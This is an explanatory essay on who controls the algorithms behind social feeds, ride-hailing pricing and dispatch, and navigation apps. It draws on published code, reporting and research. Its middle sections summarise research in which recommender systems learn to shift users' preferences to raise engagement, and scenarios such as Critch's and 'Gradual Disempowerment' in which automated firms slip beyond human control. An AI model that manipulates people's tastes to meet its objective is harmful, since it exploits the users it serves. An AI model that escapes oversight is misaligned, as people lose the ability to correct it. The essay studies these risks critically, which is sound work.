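# Who controls the algorithms behind social feeds, ride-hailing and navigation

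## What these systems do and what control over them means

Social media feeds, ride-hailing apps and navigation apps run on narrow algorithms, which are software for one task, such as ordering posts or assigning trips, with no general ability to reason or plan. An algorithm's operator is the company that runs it and can change its code and settings. X operates its feed, Uber and Lyft operate their dispatch systems, and Google operates Google Maps. These systems already influence what people read, where drivers look for work and which roads fill up, and people disagree about who controls them. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part arises because people use the word "control" for several powers that different parties can hold.

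### Three narrow systems

A social feed is an ordered list of posts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, while an algorithmic feed selects and orders posts by how it predicts the user will respond. The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is an algorithmic feed whose workings are partly public. X released code for it on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and in August released a much larger version that included the parameters for weighting different signals, Slashdot reported. According to X, the system gathers posts from followed accounts and a global pool, filters them, and predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one through recorded actions such as watching, liking, replying and sharing. It then orders the posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. The predicting model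 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X says its code comes from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released openly. The feed is not a general system, though, because its model only predicts engagement.

A ride-hailing company automates two jobs, dispatch and dynamic pricing. Dispatch assigns trip requests to drivers. Uber pairs riders and drivers in batches to cut the average wait, according to its *Matching riders with drivers*. Dynamic pricing sets fares, and in some versions drivers' pay, trip by trip. When requests in an area outnumber the available drivers, the fare goes up (Uber calls this surge pricing) and the area changes colour on the driver's map. The colours range from light orange for a small extra payment to dark red for a large one, according to Uber's *How surge pricing works*. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025),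 by Binns, Stein and colleagues, reports that Uber has calculated the passenger's fare and the driver's pay independently in London since early 2023. Uber bases both on the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone cancels, and other factors that it does not disclose. The software is narrow because it handles only trips, prices and positions.

A navigation app proposes routes. People drive more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps, according to *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), and the location data from their phones shows how fast traffic is moving on each road. Google combines this live data with each road's traffic history. Lau gives the example of the 280 freeway in Northern California, where traffic typically moves at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Estimates for short trips rely mostly on live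 data; on long trips, Google tells developers, predictions for the distant stretches rely more on history. The app then picks a route based on predicted traffic and factors such as road surface and directness. It estimates travel times and compares paths for only one driver at a time. If it ignores the delay that driver causes others, the result is what traffic researchers call selfish routing.

### The cycle they share

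All three systems work in much the same way. The system records what people do, such as liking a post, accepting a trip or moving slowly along a motorway with a phone. It uses these records to predict how people will respond, such as how likely a user is to reply to a post or how many drivers will move for a bonus of a given size. It then chooses an output, which may be an order of posts, a price or a route. The system records how people react, and the operator eventually retrains the predictive model on data that includes those reactions.

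This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output changes the behaviour that becomes its next input. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues focus on this loop in *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023). They trace it through social media, online shops and urban mapping, and stress that the collective results are often unintended. *Social Physics* (2026) describes the same loop and extends it to sellers, who change their strategy when a marketplace changes which products it displays.

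The feedback loop runs at different speeds. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lyft's system for positioning drivers produces new incentives every two minutes. This needs no retraining, because the drivers' new positions become the next input. Retraining is slower. When lockdowns cut worldwide traffic by up to half in early 2020, older records became a poor guide, and Google adjusted its models to favour the previous two to four weeks, according to Lau. People outside the companies mostly don't know how often other platforms retrain, and Pedreschi and colleagues list this among the gaps that hold back research.

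The data in such a loop is partly a record of the system's own earlier output. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, in which software sends officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers find crime where they are, their reports go back into the data, and the software sends still more officers to the same places. After enough rounds, the simulated map of crime no longer resembled the historical one. Ensign's group proposed a correction that made further deployment to a district less likely as reports from it came in. Feeds have a milder form of the problem, since users can't reply to a post that the feed never displayed. The effects of these systems are also hard to measure from outside because, as *Social Physics* points out, they often run with no untreated control group. For example, there may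 be no comparable city without navigation apps to set beside one that has them.

The system chooses one output over another based on its objective, the measurable quantity that the operator built it to raise or lower, such as clicks, waiting time or travel time. Uber's listed principles for pricing and matching include "expanding access" and "delivering reliability", but neither can go into code until somebody picks a number to stand for it, perhaps the average wait. A feed's objective usually has several ingredients, each with a weight, which is the number that sets how much one predicted action, such as a reply, counts in a post's score. If the operator raises the weight on replies, posts likely to draw replies move up, even when what users like hasn't changed.

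Xu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lyft, give an unusually explicit example of an objective. They model a company that posts a map of bonuses by zone, waits for drivers to respond, and then matches drivers to riders. The objective is to raise net operating profit. Each match contributes *p* − *b*, where *p* is what the match is worth to the company after the driver's ordinary pay and other costs, and *b* is the bonus for the driver's current zone. A bonus therefore has to bring in matches valuable enough to cover its cost, including the money that goes to drivers who would have got a trip there anyway. A shortage of drivers alone does not justify a bonus, and two zones with the same shortage can have different bonuses. A driver who read the map as simply showing where riders are waiting would misread it. The group tested this research model on generated data and in a New York City case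 study, but it does not establish what Lyft or Uber runs today. The choice of objective matters because the same data could produce a different map if the objective were riders' average wait.

### Four parts of control

Control over a system of this kind has four parts. The first is setting the objective, including the weights. The second is foreseeing the effects, which means knowing with some confidence how people will react once the system runs on that objective, and what their reactions will add up to. The third is being able to correct bad effects. The fourth is answering for the effects, which means having to explain what happened and to pay for it or put it right.

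Foresight belongs on the list because the other powers are of little use without it. An operator that can change any number in its code, but cannot tell what the change will do, cannot reliably produce the results it wants. Foresight alone is not control, since a weather forecaster can foresee rain but cannot affect it. Answering for effects is closer to responsibility than to control in the ordinary sense, but it is often the reason people ask who is in control, and an operator that never has to answer for an effect has less reason to foresee or correct it.

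A company can control a ranking system's settings without being able to predict their effects. The ranking code Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, warned in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that this did not necessarily mean two to four times the audience. The effect of a score on reach also depends on the feedback loop between users and the ranking, so the gain could be below two or above four, depending on the user and the post. Twitter had complete control over the size of the boost, but the Institute argued that only the company could know its effect on reach, and only if it had run an experiment, which outsiders could not see.

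Public authorities can be in the opposite position, able to correct a system whose objective they didn't set. Las Vegas banned surge pricing in 2020 as part of its response to Covid. Uber says that service then became far less reliable, that drivers lost earnings, and that the governor eventually created an exemption. Uber has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures. If it is right, the authorities had the power to correct the system but misjudged the effects. Uber's own staff can intervene more precisely, by capping surge prices in one area during an emergency.

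Drivers do not set the algorithm's weights and cannot edit its code, but some predict its behavior well enough to move the price for a few minutes at a time. Reports from Reagan National Airport in Washington suggest that drivers there switched off their apps together so that the system would register a shortage and raise the fare. Schröder, Storch and colleagues followed up these reports in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020).

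### One driver and an airport queue

Airport trips account for about 15% of Uber's gross bookings, according to its IPO filing. A driver in the city might see the airport turn dark red on the map, drive there empty, and find a long line of other drivers in the waiting lot.

There is evidence that surge-pricing maps influence where ride-hailing drivers go, even when nobody orders them to move. In a survey experiment with 576 American drivers, Ashkrof, Correia and Cats (2022), in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, found that surge pricing drew drivers towards the marked areas and that distance put them off. Those were stated choices, which people do not always follow on the road. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, a study on Uber's research pages, used data on real movements. An outage hid the map from some drivers across ten major cities, and whether drivers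 could see it made a statistically significant difference to where they went.

*Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* (Castro, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes how ride-hailing platforms have assigned airport trips. Platforms used to give each request to the nearest driver, so drivers crowded the terminals and blocked traffic. Many platforms then switched to a virtual first-in, first-out queue, which cleared the roads but gave drivers a reason to hold out for long trips. A short trip from Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $10 to $20 on average and a long one could pay $60, and a driver at the head of the queue who turned down an offer would get another within seconds. Each refusal takes about ten seconds, so after twelve of them a rider has waited two minutes and will probably cancel, even though drivers are waiting for passengers.

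Newser's *LAX Is a Surprisingly Tough Place to Be an Uber Driver*, which summarises a New York Times report, says about 300 drivers were in the virtual line at Los Angeles airport most of the time, for a lot with room for 200 cars. One man who arrived on a Tuesday morning was 256th. In Mint's *Uber, Ola, Mega Cabs fares at Bengaluru Kempegowda airport getting costlier*, drivers at Bengaluru's airport said they waited two to three hours for one booking, and passengers said they waited 40 to 60 minutes. The drivers partly blamed weak international traffic, and a drivers' leader accused some operators of holding cars back to push up fares, so such queues can have more than one cause.

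The operator set the system's objective and wrote its pricing and queueing rules. The driver also had an objective, to earn more that afternoon, but it applied to only one car. The line formed as many drivers each decided for themselves to join it. Castro and colleagues cite Naor's 1969 result that when people decide for themselves whether to join a first-come queue, more of them join than would be best for everyone, because nobody counts the delay they cause to others.

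Uber used to be better able than its drivers to predict how long they would wait for a ride at an airport. Drivers saw only their place in the line, and Uber acknowledged in *From a "lot" to a little* (2019) that some went to the waiting lot with no clear idea of how long they would be there. Uber built a model to predict demand and began showing drivers an estimated wait before they set out. It reported good results from the first few airports but published no numbers. The feature gives drivers some foresight too, though the estimate applies only to someone who joins the line at that moment.

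The operator also controls most of the ways to fix problems with the system. Uber lets a driver who accepts a short trip go to the front of the airport line on the next visit, which gives drivers less reason to refuse such trips. Castro and colleagues, who include an Uber researcher, proposed offering each declined trip to a random driver in the next group down the line. In simulations with Chicago data, this substantially increased completed trips, revenue and drivers' earnings. Drivers themselves can do little except leave, and Mission Local reported that at San Francisco's airport in 2023, even going out for a burger sent a driver to the back of the line.

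In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that the time drivers spend logged in and available for trips is working time. Uber still pays only for the drive to the pickup and the trip itself, according to Binns and colleagues, so it can have more drivers waiting at no extra cost. British drivers are therefore not paid for the time they spend waiting in the airport lot.

### Three answers

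Three answers are commonly given to the question of who controls these systems. The first is that nobody does, because the effects come from millions of reactions that no one planned or can reliably predict. The second is that the companies and their owners do, because they choose the objective, set the weights and can change both. The third is that the participants do, because the behaviour of users, drivers and outside groups feeds the system, and they can learn to influence its output in their favour.

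## The case that nobody is in control

The historian of science George Dyson gives the first answer in its most sweeping form in *Childhood's End*, an essay published on the website Edge on New Year's Day 2019. He argues that programmers once controlled computers because they wrote the instructions. Then computers multiplied faster than people could write for them, and machines began supplying instructions to other machines. There is now more code than ever, in his account, and it is hard to find anyone in control.

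Dyson's examples are a search engine, a live traffic map and a social network. Each began as a model of something outside it, and people came to rely on it so heavily that it changed the thing it modelled. A live map affects traffic much more than a printed one because drivers change their routes in response, and the map then shows the jams they have made or avoided. If enough drivers subscribe to one, Dyson wrote, "traffic is controlled, with no central model except the traffic itself". He thought search engines had gone from mapping what people mean to defining it, and that the social network's model of people's connections had become the connections.

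Some argue that the feedback loop between an algorithm and its users leaves nobody in control. Dyson compared such networks of software and people to analog computers, whose complexity lies in how the parts connect and not in any code. Someone who read all of a navigation app's code would still not know which roads will be full on Friday, because that depends on how thousands of drivers respond to the app's advice. Individually sensible choices can also produce a result that nobody wants, as in Braess's paradox, where a new road makes everyone's trip slower.

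Dyson's essay is short, gives no data and overstates at least one example, because Google does have a central model of traffic, which its engineers adjusted during the 2020 lockdowns. Dyson wrote that "No one is at the controls" but also that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. These claims are consistent only if the gatekeepers have power over people but cannot steer where that power leads.

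Hodson wrote in *No one in control* (2015), a New Scientist feature, that a single algorithm can be understood, but companies nest algorithms inside one another or join them together, which makes it hard to predict what they will do with real data. For an hour on 12 December 2014, a software glitch put phones, mattresses and fancy-dress costumes on sale at Amazon for a penny each. Amazon cancelled many of the orders, but its automated system had already dispatched others, and a handful of independent traders lost stock worth tens of thousands of dollars. Hodson also reported that Aniko Hannak, a researcher at Northeastern University, had found that Google personalised about 12% of searches, and that Google's engineers thanked her because they had never measured this themselves.

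Amazon's staff could see what was wrong and act on it, though too late for some sellers. Google's engineers had full control over personalisation but had not checked how often it took effect. An outsider's measurement was enough to fill that gap in their knowledge.

In *Mark Zuckerberg Can't Stop You From Reading This* (BuzzFeed News, 2017), Charlie Warzel argued that Zuckerberg ran Facebook but did not fully control the automated systems that drove engagement on it. Facebook was then facing questions about Russian advertising, and Warzel's evidence was mostly a series of unpleasant surprises. The news organisation ProPublica had found, for instance, that advertisers could target Facebook users by anti-Semitic keywords, and that an algorithm had created those categories without anyone choosing them.

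### How a feed can gain by changing its users

Research on recommender systems, the software that picks which items a person sees, gives reason to expect surprises of this kind. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell considered how a feed could get as many clicks as possible. He wrote that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they already like to click on. Once users are predictable, the feed can pick items that they are likely to click. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

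The argument does not depend on the algorithms being intelligent or having intentions. Russell, quoted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, wrote that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but matter because they directly influence billions of people. Training keeps whichever settings scored well, including any that scored well because they changed the users. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls this an example of the observer effect, in which measuring something alters it. A system that learns people's preferences from their behaviour is often not neutral towards those preferences.

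Russell doubts that anyone can write an objective that would solve the problem. As Quanta Magazine (2020) summarised his view, it is impossible to include every goal and exception in the formula and weight them all correctly, or even to know what the right ones are.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made the argument testable in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a feed scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score rises if the feed predicts better, but also if users become easier to predict, either because their interests move towards what the feed shows them or because the unpredictable ones leave. Inflammatory posts might please users with extreme views and drive moderate users away, which would raise the score.

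Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change users "present" whenever changing them would raise the system's score, and "hidden" if the training method gives the system no way to learn that. A feed trained only on the next click isn't rewarded for changing its users in ways that would raise its score next month, so the incentive exists but doesn't affect what the feed learns. Krueger and colleagues worried that engineers could reveal a hidden incentive by accident.

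To show how, the researchers had a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program whose training counts only the current round should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then kept the scoring the same but added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and the best performers regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, another standard method, led to cooperation in three out of five runs even without a population.

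Krueger and colleagues got a similar result from a simulated news feed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. An engineer who changes the training method to improve accuracy can therefore increase the drift without meaning to. The drift itself is not evidence about real readers, because the researchers wrote into the simulation that showing an article raises interest in its topic. As a remedy, they tried repeatedly moving each learner to a different copy of the simulation so that it could not be rewarded for its own influence. This worked in the simple games but not in the news feed.

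### The next click and the long run

Small effects can add up to a change in users' tastes that nobody chose. Suppose a feed has two topics, and users click on the first 50% of the time and on the second 52% of the time. The feed shows only the topic with the higher rate, which is the second. Suppose also that each showing makes users slightly fonder of that topic and raises its click rate by 0.1 percentage points. After 200 showings, its rate has risen by 20 points to 72%, while the first topic's is still 50%. The engineers set clicks as the objective, the software compared two rates, and the users clicked on some of what they were shown. Anyone who saw only the final rates would think the users had strongly preferred the second topic all along.

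That feed optimized only for the next click. It changed its users' tastes, but its objective did not reward that change, and it would have made the same choices if those tastes had been fixed.

If each showing of the first topic added 0.002 to its click rate, twice as much as a showing of the second, the next-click feed would still show only the second topic, because 0.52 is more than 0.50. It would collect about 124 clicks over 200 showings. A feed that showed only the first topic would get fewer clicks at first, but its click rate would catch up after 20 showings and its total after 41. It would finish with about 140 clicks, and its users would by then be clicking on that topic 90% of the time. A system designed to maximize total clicks over the whole period can therefore do better by starting with what people like less, if their taste for it grows faster.

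*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend of training recommender systems for long-term engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. Companies typically do this through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards that may arrive much later.

Carroll, Russell and colleagues compared next-click and long-run recommenders on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as an angle, and all the users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users with certain other tastes choose less randomly, so a feed could get more engagement from users whose tastes had shifted that way. The long-run recommender pushed users' tastes strongly towards one angle and got more engagement than the next-click recommender, 7.49 against 5.71 on the paper's scale.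 When the researchers valued the same items by users' original tastes, the next-click recommender scored 1.99 and the long-run one −0.08, so by those tastes the long-run recommender was giving its users nothing of value.

The next-click recommender also pushed users in that direction, though less strongly. A short horizon removes the incentive to change users' tastes, but the feed can still change them as a side effect.

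### From one company to a whole market

A further argument is that a single operator would not help much by changing its training method, because the pressure comes from the market. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that continue regardless of who performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is at the front. Sometimes it is easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

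Critch's main example is a fictional story in which companies automate their management because rivals that do so are faster, until a web of automated firms trades mostly with itself and people can no longer stop it. He tells several versions. In one, software replaces the managers first, in another the engineers, and in a third the banks adapt instead of falling behind. All of them end badly because competition keeps favouring the faster firms. Critch wrote every ending himself, so the repetition explains the idea but isn't evidence for it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who commented on the essay as tkgilbert, emphasises market structure. To explain such an outcome, he would look at whether there are monopolies, regulators or unions before looking at what any particular firm did.

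The same mechanism could work on today's social feeds. Suppose one company decides to show fewer of its most engaging posts. If users drift to a rival, the company loses advertising, and its board has a reason to reverse the decision or replace whoever made it, though a new chief executive would face the same rivals. The strength of this pressure depends on how easily users leave, and a dominant network might be able to give up a good deal of engagement before its business suffered.

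*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work and cooperation, which limits how badly the systems can treat people. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Governments may do little to prevent this, because companies can spend their profits from automation on influencing policy and public opinion. All of this can happen without any AI system planning it, as long as people and institutions follow their own local incentives.

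Kulveit and colleagues treat recommendation algorithms as an early, mild case of the problem they describe. They say these algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that its producers cater to the algorithms' quirks. But their main argument concerns AI far more capable than a feed or a dispatch system, and they accept that human decisions still guide most economic activity. They treat dependence on people as a safeguard, and the narrow systems in use today still have it. A ride-hailing company needs drivers to accept its trips, and a feed without users has no audience to sell to advertisers.

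In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one treat technology as if it moved on its own. He says they include feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows an image from Roland's 2016 book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it.

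The objection is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they say it is still possible to intervene. But they mostly treat resistance as something that competition wears down, which does not always happen. Competition between the apps did not stop Las Vegas from banning surge pricing in 2020.

### Can anyone intervene?

Much of the technical case rests on theory and simulation. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which a long-run recommender would profit from changing people's tastes, and warn that not all real settings are like that. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post about Russell's passage, called his claim "pretty bold and surprising". A year later Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the extent of undesirable, manipulative influence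 on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell had put the point much more firmly in his book. Measurement is hard because a company can record clicks but not the preferences behind them. When someone starts clicking on a new topic, either the feed or something else in their life may have changed their taste.

Even if feeds change tastes, operators may still be able to limit the effect. In the first version of the toy example, an engineer could limit the second topic to half the showings. The rates after 200 showings would then be 0.60 and 0.62, and the gap would be no wider than at the start. Somebody at the company also decides whether the system should count the next click or the next year's clicks. Operators do revise such choices, as Facebook did when it changed its ranking in 2018. Among the four parts of control, the case that nobody is in control is strongest for foresight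 and weakest for the objective, which somebody always sets.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a more general remedy. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to forecast how an unreleased feed would change users' tastes. They then changed the long-run recommender's objective to also reward items that would have suited users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. When the recommender was trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked, the new version scored 6.21 by their original tastes, compared with −0.08 for the old one. The improvement was about as large when it had only the forecasting model to learn from. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 in the full-knowledge test, a loss of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues call slight. If the method works on real people, which nobody has shown, an operator could gain some foresight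 and some power of correction by giving up engagement.

The claim that nobody is in control also suits the companies. Warzel thought the platforms' favourite excuse, that they are only technology companies, was partly true, but he also called it a "convenient cop-out" in BuzzFeed News. If nobody controls a feed, it is hard to say who should answer for the harm it does, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

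Those who think nobody is in control can reply that operators can change a system without getting the result they want. Users react to the correction too, and the operator may predict those reactions no better than the earlier ones. The population experiment is a small example, since its engineers would have changed only the training method and found that the program behaved differently.

A second reply, based on Critch's argument, is that few companies will give up 30% of their engagement while their rivals keep theirs. Critch doesn't dismiss action aimed at particular companies, but he thinks it may not be enough unless the conditions under which they all compete also change. Kulveit and colleagues cite a related argument by the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe. He holds that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a while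 to make choices that don't help them compete.

It is also unclear what a correction should aim for. An operator that wanted to undo the new taste in the toy example might try to bring users back to 0.52. But people often change their minds for good reasons, and a feed that held them to their first preferences would also be controlling them. Carroll and colleagues ran into this problem, so they used the random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. However, a random feed also influences people, as does every other way of choosing posts, so the operator can choose between influences but has no neutral feed to return to.

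## The case that companies and their owners are in control

If no feed is neutral, whoever picks the feed has some power over its readers. Supporters of this view say that power lies with the company operating the feed and with whoever owns or runs the company. They need not claim that anyone can predict what a billion users will do. Their evidence is the weights that employees type into a file and the occasions when an executive had those weights changed. Ride-hailing companies have similar control through their formulas for fares and pay, but leaks and published code make feeds easier to study.

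### How a feed scores a post

Once the ranking system has gathered candidate posts and predicted how likely the user is to take each action on them, it multiplies each probability by the weight for that action and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

X's feed algorithm filters out posts it should not show, such as those that break the rules, and ranks the rest by score. Some filters run before the scoring and some after. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's August 2026 code whose author read the code with the help of AI, gives the numbers for one request. A few thousand candidates go in, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the user. The other 15 are spares, because some posts will fail a later check on whether X may show them.

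Suppose the model gives post A a 0.05 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a reply. Post B gets 0.03 for a like and 0.02 for a reply. If both weights are 1, A wins by 0.06 to 0.05. If the reply weight is 15, a number someone at the company chose, B wins by 0.33 to 0.20. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and any reply weight above 2 would put B first.

X's model predicts about sixty things. According to JOPR, X gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying a post's link 20. With those weights, post B would outscore post A by 0.115 to 0.075. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. If only post A qualified for that bonus, it would lead by 0.225 to 0.115.

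The formula multiplies the weight for reporting a post, −234, by the chance that this viewer will report it. A one-in-a-thousand chance therefore lowers the post's score by 0.234. Reports are so rare that a small weight would have almost no effect. The formula does not count how many people have already reported the post, so the claim that circulated, that one report cancels 468 likes, misreads it.

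After the sum, X adjusts the score further. It multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. X can also raise one post from a small account to about fifteenth place. Somebody at X chose each of these numbers, deciding, for example, how much a stranger's post should count against a friend's or how often one author may appear.

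### Facebook changes the points

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. Rachel Metz of CNN Business, who saw internal documents, reports that the company drew up a plan that December to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", and launched it in early 2018. The measure gave points for actions such as likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and also depended on how well the people involved knew each other. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) that a like earned one point, a reaction emoji five and a significant comment 30.

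Facebook had weighted emoji reactions, including the angry face, at five times a like since 2017, before the 2018 change, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so suggests a stronger response to the post, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Post's reporting, says that the full formula had more than 10,000 variables, and that an average post scored a few hundred points while a few posts scored a billion or more. With so many variables, it is hard to say why one post ranked above another, but Facebook's staff could still change a weight for everyone at once.

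Facebook hurriedly changed how it ranked posts after the US election of November 2020, when false claims about the vote were spreading on the site. As Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times, in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020), Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a normally minor score that Facebook gave publishers for the quality of their journalism. Outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages on both sides became less so. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Facebook treated it as temporary.

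This episode is better evidence of control than the 2018 change. Facebook wanted people to see more mainstream news, so it raised a weight tied directly to publishers, and people saw more of it. In 2018 it had raised the weights on comments and reactions and relied on users to produce the friendly exchanges it said it wanted.

### Exceptions for particular people

An owner can also ask for special treatment. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, a post by President Biden drew about 29 million views and one by Musk about nine million. In *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023), published in the newsletter Platformer, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that about 80 people then worked on the problem, and that Twitter began boosting Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 through a setting that applied only to him. Musk denied that his posts had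 risen above their normal levels.

The code Twitter published that March had labels for posts by Musk and for Democrats and Republicans. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann says earlier versions like this one directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts. But a label is weaker evidence than a multiplier, because engineers could use it just to measure how a change affected each group. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) says Twitter later removed the code that measured these groups.

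In a statistical study, *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (2024), Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic compared engagement with Musk's account and those of other prominent users. They found that engagement with his posts changed sharply around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Views then rose by 138% and retweets by 238%, and his account gained more than the others did.

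Graham and Andrejevic are inclined to attribute the timing to a change in the algorithm. But interest in Musk may simply have risen because a gunman had shot at Trump that day and Musk's endorsement was news around the world. The comparison accounts would rule this out only if the news had raised interest in them as much as in Musk. Graham and Andrejevic had public counts of views and retweets but no access to X's settings, so the 2023 report, which describes a specific intervention, is better evidence of an owner's control.

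*TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (Emily Baker-White, Forbes, 2023) describes how TikTok employees could "heat" a video, which meant the system would show it until it reached a set number of views, whatever its score. According to an internal document, heated videos made up around 1 to 2% of daily views. TikTok responded that it promotes some videos to introduce celebrities and new creators, and that these make up about 0.002% of the videos in users' feeds, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Baker-White's sources also said that some employees had heated their own accounts or those of friends. Control within a company can therefore end up with people its owners and managers didn't intend to have it.

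### What X has published

X has released more of its ranking code than any other large network, so it is the best place to check how much people still decide. In 2023 Twitter published the structure of its ranking system and a weighted formula. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author then answered counted as much as 75. CSMaP pointed out that key parameters, the trained model and the data were missing, and its researcher Sol Messing said in *Twitter's transparency theater* that Twitter had not released the model behind the most important part of the algorithm.

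The January 2026 release described a different design. According to its documentation, quoted in the newsletter helloai, X had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that a person devised, such as a measure of how often two users interact. The new model learns which patterns in a user's history matter. But X left out the numerical weights, and *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers told Engadget the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand the feed.

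In July Musk promised to publish X's codebase without exception and to let outsiders check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release included the weights. Bell's Engadget article *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their posts…* (2026) reports that X held back its advertising code and details that might help people game the ranking, and had not yet delivered the promised audit. Outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their test confirms that the code works, but X could still run different settings on its own servers.

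A learned model has therefore replaced many of the hand-written rules. It makes the predictions, but people still set the weights, the 0.75 for strangers' posts and the bonus for mutual follows. X also has separate rules on what it may show at all, with 26 more checks for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. For Brazil's 2026 elections, one filter removes certain posts from recommendations, and a comment above it in the code quotes the Brazilian law. A government can thus put a rule into the feed too, though X's staff have to write it.

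The learned part of the algorithm weakens the case for company control in one respect. A political tilt in a feed doesn't prove that the owner wanted it, because the model can learn the tilt from users' past behaviour. If posts from one political side tend to draw more replies, the model will predict more replies for them and the reply weight will lift them, even if nobody at the company wrote code to favour that side. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which X's feed changed some users' opinions, but it also cites an earlier study which found that Twitter's feed already prioritised right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

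The operator still chooses what the model learns to predict. In October 2026 Musk announced a new ranking model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and a second model trained to find posts that people read to the end. The second model helps gather posts before they are scored, so it affects which posts get a score at all. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not said how much weight either model has relative to likes and replies, or whether every user already has them. Knowing every weight in the August code would not be enough to work out the effect of this change.

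Companies also exert control through the data their models learn from. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. A company that publishes its code without its users' records therefore leaves out much of what determines the feed.

### TikTok's new American owners

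Governments have fought over who controls a feed's algorithm. A 2024 American law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to give up control of the app's US operation or see it banned. The law also barred ByteDance and the separated US operation from working together to run the recommendation algorithm. Congress evidently believed that whoever ran the algorithm could influence what Americans saw.

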